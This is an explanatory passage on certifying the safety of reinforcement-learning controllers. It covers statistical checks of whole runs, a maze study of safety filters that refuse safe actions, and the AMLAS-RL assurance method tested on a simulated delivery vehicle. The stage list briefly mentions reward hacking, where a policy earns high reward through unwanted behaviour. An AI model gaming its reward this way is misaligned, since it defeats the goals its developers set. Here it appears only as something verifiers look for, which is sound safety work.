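Memory multiplies the number of states. A robot that may visit ten delivery points in any order needs $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ memory values to record which ones it has visited, so a grid for its motion becomes 1,024 times larger.

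Krasowski, Akella and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications*, therefore check whole runs instead of states. In their example, a robot must avoid an oncoming obstacle by turning to a prescribed side. A barrier function could prevent the collision but could not easily enforce the side. They start with a controller that follows the rule and test it with random changes to its actions. A learning agent may then choose changes of up to the same size. Finally, they test the learned policy, because its changes are no longer random.

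If 300 independent runs all obey the rule, then with 95% confidence at least 99% of runs from the same distribution will obey it. This method needs only a simulator that can run the controller. But the result is an average over randomly chosen starting states, so it doesn't certify any particular one, and an unusual starting state could fail every time.

### Conservatism and dimension

A filter may reject safe actions because its certified set is too small or it lacks information. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measured the effect of missing information. A ball had to roll through a simulated maze with a randomly placed block. The filters received camera images and the ball's position and velocity, and the researchers calibrated each filter to accept about 2% of hazardous actions.

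One filter used the compressed description from the planner's world model, which had lost the information about the block. In each of 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, an action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other, but the filter made the same decision for both. It refused 30% of safe actions overall. Where the goal was reachable, the ball reached it in 39% of episodes, compared with 72% without a filter. Another filter used a separate network trained only to predict safety. It refused 16% of safe actions, and the ball reached the goal in 72% of episodes. Adding the safety labels to the world model's own training hardly helped.

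The filter that had lost the block still met its overall target, but it accepted 15% of the hazards that the block caused. A filter can therefore meet a bound averaged over all hazards while failing much more often on one type. Mootz and colleagues also calibrated the filters on random actions, so the bound doesn't strictly apply to the planner's proposals. Their results come from one maze and one world model.

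Every method of certifying systems with many variables has a limitation. Hamilton–Jacobi grids can handle only a few variables, a backup policy limits the certified set to states it can recover from, and Alavi and colleagues' method requires a monotone system. Neural approximations can handle many variables without requiring special structure, but their guarantees are usually weaker.

### Evidence beyond a proof

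Safety engineers use an *assurance case* to argue that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It combines proofs with other evidence, including evidence that the requirements and the model are the right ones. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapted AMLAS, an existing method for machine learning, to reinforcement learning. Their version, AMLAS-RL, has six stages:

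1. Describe the system and its surroundings, and decide which safety requirements the learned policy has to meet.
2. Turn these into requirements that developers can implement.
3. Plan the training and testing. If the training uses a simulator, show that it reproduces the real dynamics and covers the conditions of use.
4. Train the policy and record the design decisions, including the reward function.
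5. Have a separate team look for failures with a test plan that the developers have not seen.
6. Test the policy in the complete system and record the sequences of events that lead to errors.

If the policy fails at any stage, the developers return to an earlier one. The separate team also looks for *reward hacking*, in which a policy earns a high reward through behaviour that nobody wanted.

Imrie and colleagues applied the first five stages to a simulated delivery vehicle. It had to reach its goal before running out of energy on at least 60% of missions. It could hit an obstacle on no more than 10% and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. In the developers' 1,000 trials, it reached the goal 60.2% of the time, hit an obstacle 7.6% of the time and spent an average of 15.9 steps in unsafe zones. The verification team's random trials gave similar results. The team then ran 250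 trials in which the vehicle started close to the obstacle. It reached the goal in only 57.6% of these and spent an average of 23.5 steps in unsafe zones, so Imrie and colleagues advise going back to the third stage.

The example supports testing difficult starting states separately, because random trials seldom include them. But the earlier passes were weaker evidence than they seemed. With 1,000 trials, the margin of error on 60.2% is about three percentage points, so the true rate could easily be below 60%. The 20-step limit applies to every mission, and many missions could exceed it even with an average of 15.9 steps.

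The verification team also built a simplified probabilistic model of the vehicle and checked the requirements on it by computer. In the published formulas, the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle are swapped, so the formulas require the vehicle to crash on at least 60% of missions and reach the goal on at most 10%. The reported results suggest that this is only a misprint, but a model checker given those formulas would not have detected the error.
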